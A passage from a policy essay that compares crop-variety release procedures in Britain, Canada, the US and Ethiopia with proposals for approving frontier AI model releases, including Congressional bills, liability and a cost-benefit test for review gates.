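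| An independent committee | Wheat in Britain and Canada | Licensing, as proposed in Congress |
| The developer, while buyers rely on labels, lawsuits and independent trials | Most US crops | Public benchmarks of how useful models are |

### The developer's own committee

Clemson University in South Carolina has bred more than 100 plant varieties and decides for itself when to release one. According to its *Agronomic Crop Variety Trials* page, the breeder writes a proposal with supporting data, a release committee comments on it, and the chief operating officer of the university's experiment station approves or rejects it. OpenAI's procedure is much the same. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and top management decides.

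The argument for letting developers decide for themselves is that their staff see problems first and can act on weak evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra while it was still unsure how dangerous the model was. An outside committee that had to justify overruling a company might have waited for firmer results. Developers can also stop a training run, long before there is a release to approve. But the managers who make that decision can reverse it the following week, and they are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety.

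The White House has pressed companies to strengthen these internal checks. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its accord on 29 September and agreed on deadlines on 3 December. Each is to set up an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding and has no penalties for missed deadlines, so a board that receives an alarming audit can still approve the release.

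### Publishing reasons

A duty to publish reasons takes little work to meet and barely slows anyone down. It also creates a record, so a developer that wrote down a danger and released the model anyway would have a hard time telling a court later that nobody could have known.

Crop variety approval is only loosely comparable to AI release testing. According to Turner and Bishaw (2016), in *A Review of Variety Release Procedures and Related Issues*, a vegetable variety can join the EU's list by passing tests of distinctness, uniformity and stability, without a performance trial. Listing therefore establishes the variety's identity, and the market judges its merits. They suggest that other countries consider a more open system of declaration for vegetables, because so many varieties are available through international trade.

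A developer can comply with California's law without explaining much. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which meets the requirement with a "barebones" framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. Readers can criticise such a document, but the law gives officials no realistic way to demand a better one.

### Why breeders should not control the committee

Turner and Bishaw visited Egypt, Ethiopia and Pakistan between November 2011 and February 2012, when Ug99, a new strain of wheat stem rust, was spreading. They asked a wide range of people in each country's seed system how the country could get resistant varieties to farmers sooner.

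Breeders from public institutes used to hold many of the seats on national release committees. Turner and Bishaw report concerns that such members might favour their own institutes and mark down candidates from private companies or foreign countries. Members might also approve more public varieties to make the breeders look productive. Turner and Bishaw propose an independent committee that represents a range of interests, with neither breeders nor official institutions dominating. Farmers and seed companies may also notice merits and faults that breeders overlook.

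These are reasons to expect bias, but Turner and Bishaw don't count biased decisions or compare committees before and after reform. The argument from incentives is still a good one, and it implies that a captured committee can be too lenient and too strict at once. If the leading AI companies filled a release committee, they could approve one another's models too easily and set tests that a newcomer couldn't afford.

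### What slow approval costs

In the same review, Turner and Bishaw are just as concerned about delay. They say official testing should take two years, but in the worst cases varieties spend four or five years in the system. Suppose a new wheat adds 3% to a yield of three tonnes per hectare and farmers would grow it on a million hectares. Each year of unnecessary delay would then mean 90,000 tonnes less grain.

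Delay can do far more harm when a disease is spreading. Kubsa in Ethiopia and Seher-06 in Pakistan were dominant wheats until rust overcame them, and farmers growing such a wheat need a replacement quickly. Slow approval also encourages people to bypass it. Seed gets out of research stations into nearby villages, or traders smuggle in varieties that farmers across the border already grow, and then nobody can be sure which variety is in a field.

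The project behind the review cut the delay while keeping the committee. Egypt ran its two sets of tests at the same time. Egypt, Ethiopia and Pakistan all began multiplying seed before approval so that it would be ready if a variety passed, and Ethiopia moved rust-resistant wheats to release within one year. Between 2009 and 2012 Ethiopia released eight resistant varieties, Pakistan five and Egypt two. A committee can therefore move quickly in an emergency, though these counts don't measure how well the varieties held up afterwards.

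Turner and Bishaw also recommend provisional listing when doubts remain after two years. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer sell to a limited set of customers while testing continues. OpenAI and Anthropic already choose to release some models this way.

### The American seed market

Most crop varieties in the United States need no official performance approval, so the company or institute that bred a variety decides when to sell it. Federal law requires truthful labels on seed sold across state lines, including on purity and germination, but the seller does not have to show that the variety yields well.

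Farmers get that information from trials run by universities, farmers' associations and others. Clemson charges $600 for each maize, cotton, soybean or small-grain entry and publishes the results for growers. No law requires companies to enter, so they can skip a trial they expect to lose, and farmers have to notice which varieties are missing. Clemson also breeds crops, so it has conflicts of interest too. Farmers are protected because there are several testers, and none of them can keep a variety off the market or put one on it.

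Free release allows varieties that a national committee might refuse. Turner and Bishaw point out that trials averaged over many places favour varieties that do fairly well everywhere. A variety that excels in a single valley can therefore be passed over, but under free release a farmer there can still buy it.

Turner and Bishaw accept that the market may be a good enough judge of varieties where farming is advanced and competition is strong. Elsewhere, they warn, a company can heavily advertise a poor variety, knowing that it won't last, and farmers with varied land and little money may take years to find out that it is poor. Buyers also can't tell the identity or quality of seed by looking at it, so they depend heavily on brands and consumer law.

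This arrangement already works reasonably well for judging how useful an AI model is. Customers can compare public benchmarks, try the model on their own tasks and cancel if it falls short. The arrangement works badly for dangerous abilities, because the people harmed are often not customers.

Liability is the market-based approach to this problem. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for people who are not an AI developer's customers to sue it. Liability is attractive because it leaves the release decision with the people who know most about the model and makes them pay if they are wrong. It also involves no approval queue and no committee to lobby.

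But a court can't collect more than the company has. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer would expect to pay only $50 million, so it has a financial reason to take ten times more risk than it should. Victims may also struggle to prove which company's model an attacker used. Liability is therefore much better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to the catastrophes that capability thresholds address.

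### Canada's argument over registration

Canada still requires registration for wheat, and critics say this slows innovation. Rob Graf, Pierre Hucl and Ron DePauw defended the system in a letter to Seed World Canada in November 2025. They argued that thorough testing prevents costly mistakes, and that consistent data often lead farmers to adopt a new variety sooner than in countries without such data.

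If the second claim is right, requiring approval can delay the first sale and still lead most buyers to trust the product sooner. A hospital might likewise adopt an AI model sooner if someone independent had checked it. But the claim needs figures comparing adoption in several countries, and Pick's *On-Farm Trials Are the Future in Improving Crop Yield, Seed Performance Decisions* reports none from the letter.

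Pick, who co-founded the seed company Pickseed and joined the trade in 1956, answered the letter in January 2026. He recalls many public trial sites in his early years, which dwindled as governments cut funding. In forage crops, near-copies of existing varieties multiplied despite registration, and he doubts that the trial plots are uniform enough to give useful results. He expects more farmers to run their own trials, as growers of hybrid maize already do. Yet he agrees with Graf, Hucl and DePauw that Canada should improve registration rather than abandon it. His complaint is about the trials used for registration, whose quality depends on the fields and money available.

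Farmers' own trials have the advantage of measuring how a variety suits the farm where it will grow, but they are less accurate than they look. Based on the wheat trial variances used earlier, the error in estimating a variety's long-run yield on that farm from three plots in one season would have a standard deviation of about 350 kg per hectare, compared with about 240 kg when predicting it from official results at ten other sites over two years. The farmer could match the official accuracy with two seasons of trials, but would have to grow every variety of interest in both seasons before choosing one.

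### Who can block an AI model now

The United States has no general law requiring approval of frontier models, but its government has already forced one off the market. According to Bullock, the government used export controls on 12 June 2026 to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public, and it did not return until July.

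Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise. He objects that officials improvised with powers that Congress never designed for AI and that may not have covered the case, and that they gave the company no due process. A breeder whose wheat fails in Britain can read the standard beforehand, object and then appeal to a tribunal. Anthropic faced a real refusal too, but had none of those protections. The government has since completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published it.

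From August 2026, the European Commission is due to have the power to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Developers do not need approval before selling a model, so this power mainly applies after release, and it has little effect once people have downloaded the weights.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment deals largely with what content the service may produce, including about politics, so it also shows the risk that a government with the power to block releases will use it to restrict speech.

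### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three serious bills that would create a formal check on model releases, though none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

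| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Block it if dangerous, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Withhold the approval every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block it if it seems unacceptably dangerous, judged against government standards |

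FRONTIER would let officials block a model if they noticed a danger, whereas MONITOR would keep a model off the market until they approved it. If officials were too busy to act, the model would go on sale under FRONTIER but not under MONITOR. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), written for the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, argues for private verifiers, calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Bullock warns that when a company pays its own auditor, as Illinois's law provides, auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks federal rules on licences and conflicts of interest could prevent this. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by having government staff do the testing, but the government would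 have to hire people whom AI companies also want.

SAFE would also intervene earliest in development. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow or require human oversight of AI research. Its sponsors describe it as a floor for state laws, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. A developer with a new model every ten weeks would release seven or eight in that time.

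### When the review runs out of time

Any system of official review before release needs a rule for what happens if the review isn't finished in time. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

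Automatic approval at the deadline also rewards a developer for handing over its records late. Under automatic refusal, an agency that disliked a company could block its model by doing nothing. A fairer rule would start the review period only when the developer had supplied everything on a published list. If the period ended without a decision and reviewers had found nothing alarming so far, the rule would allow a limited release.

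### Weighing a gate against its costs

Delay and wrongful refusal both fall on good products, so whether a gate is worthwhile depends on how bad the bad ones are. Suppose a share *b* of models is too dangerous to release, and the gate stops a share *s* of those. Each one that gets through does harm H. A safe model brings benefit B over its predecessor before the next model replaces it. The review uses up a share *d* of that period, and officials wrongly refuse a share *w* of safe models. The gate does more good than harm if:

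b·s·H > (1 − b)·[d + w·(1 − d)]·B

Suppose one model in 50 is too dangerous to release, the gate catches half of these, and officials refuse one safe model in 20. If models last ten weeks, H has to be more than about 14 times B for a one-week review to be worthwhile, and more than about 42 times B for a four-week review. If a typical new model brings $5 billion of extra benefit, those thresholds are about $70 billion and $210 billion.

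The comparison is useful even though its inputs are invented. OpenAI's framework is meant for harms on this scale, so a quick gate could be worthwhile even if it missed half the dangerous models, though a slow one might not be. A poor wheat variety loses farmers part of a harvest, and that loss is rarely many times larger than the gain from a good variety. Poor varieties are more common than catastrophic models, which strengthens the case for testing wheat, but farmers can also notice that a variety is poor and switch. One can therefore consistently let American farmers buy what they like and still want someone outside the company to be able to refuse a model that could help cause a pandemic, because a refusal after release may come too late.

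Setting a high bar for blocking a model is one way to reduce wrongful refusals, and Anthropic proposed this in a draft bill it circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

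A company can plan for a standard like that, and officials can't use it to punish a company for political reasons. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests had won out. Anthropic answered that the bill set out sensible policies it had advocated since June. Whatever its motives, Anthropic was helping to write a rule that would restrict its own releases.

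Campaign groups want to keep companies out of that role. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined others in asking Senate leaders for binding standards set by government. But officials have interests and opinions too. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, and all three bills would place the new regulator in his department. A sceptical secretary could approve every release, and a vindictive one could delay releases by a company that had annoyed the president. Either abuse would be harder if the votes were divided, as Canada divides them among breeders, growers and buyers for crop varieties, and if decisions could be appealed to a court.

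A review that can stop a release is easier for large companies to bear. If preparing for it costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of a year's revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the original FRONTIER Act eased this burden by setting duties according to the developer's size. But size is a poor guide to danger, because a small company's model could also cross a capability threshold. It would be better to subsidise that company's tests than to excuse it from them.

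A country that requires approval for releases also can't keep out a model that someone has released abroad. Anyone can download published weights in an afternoon, whereas smuggled wheat has to be physically carried across the border. If a country blocks a model and an equally capable one appears abroad six months later, defenders have had six months to repair software or stock vaccines, but the country's own citizens have gone without the model's benefits for that time. Countries could avoid much of that loss by recognising one another's tests. Turner and Bishaw recommend this for crops that grow in similar conditions on both sides of a border, provided the countries first agree on how to run the trials.
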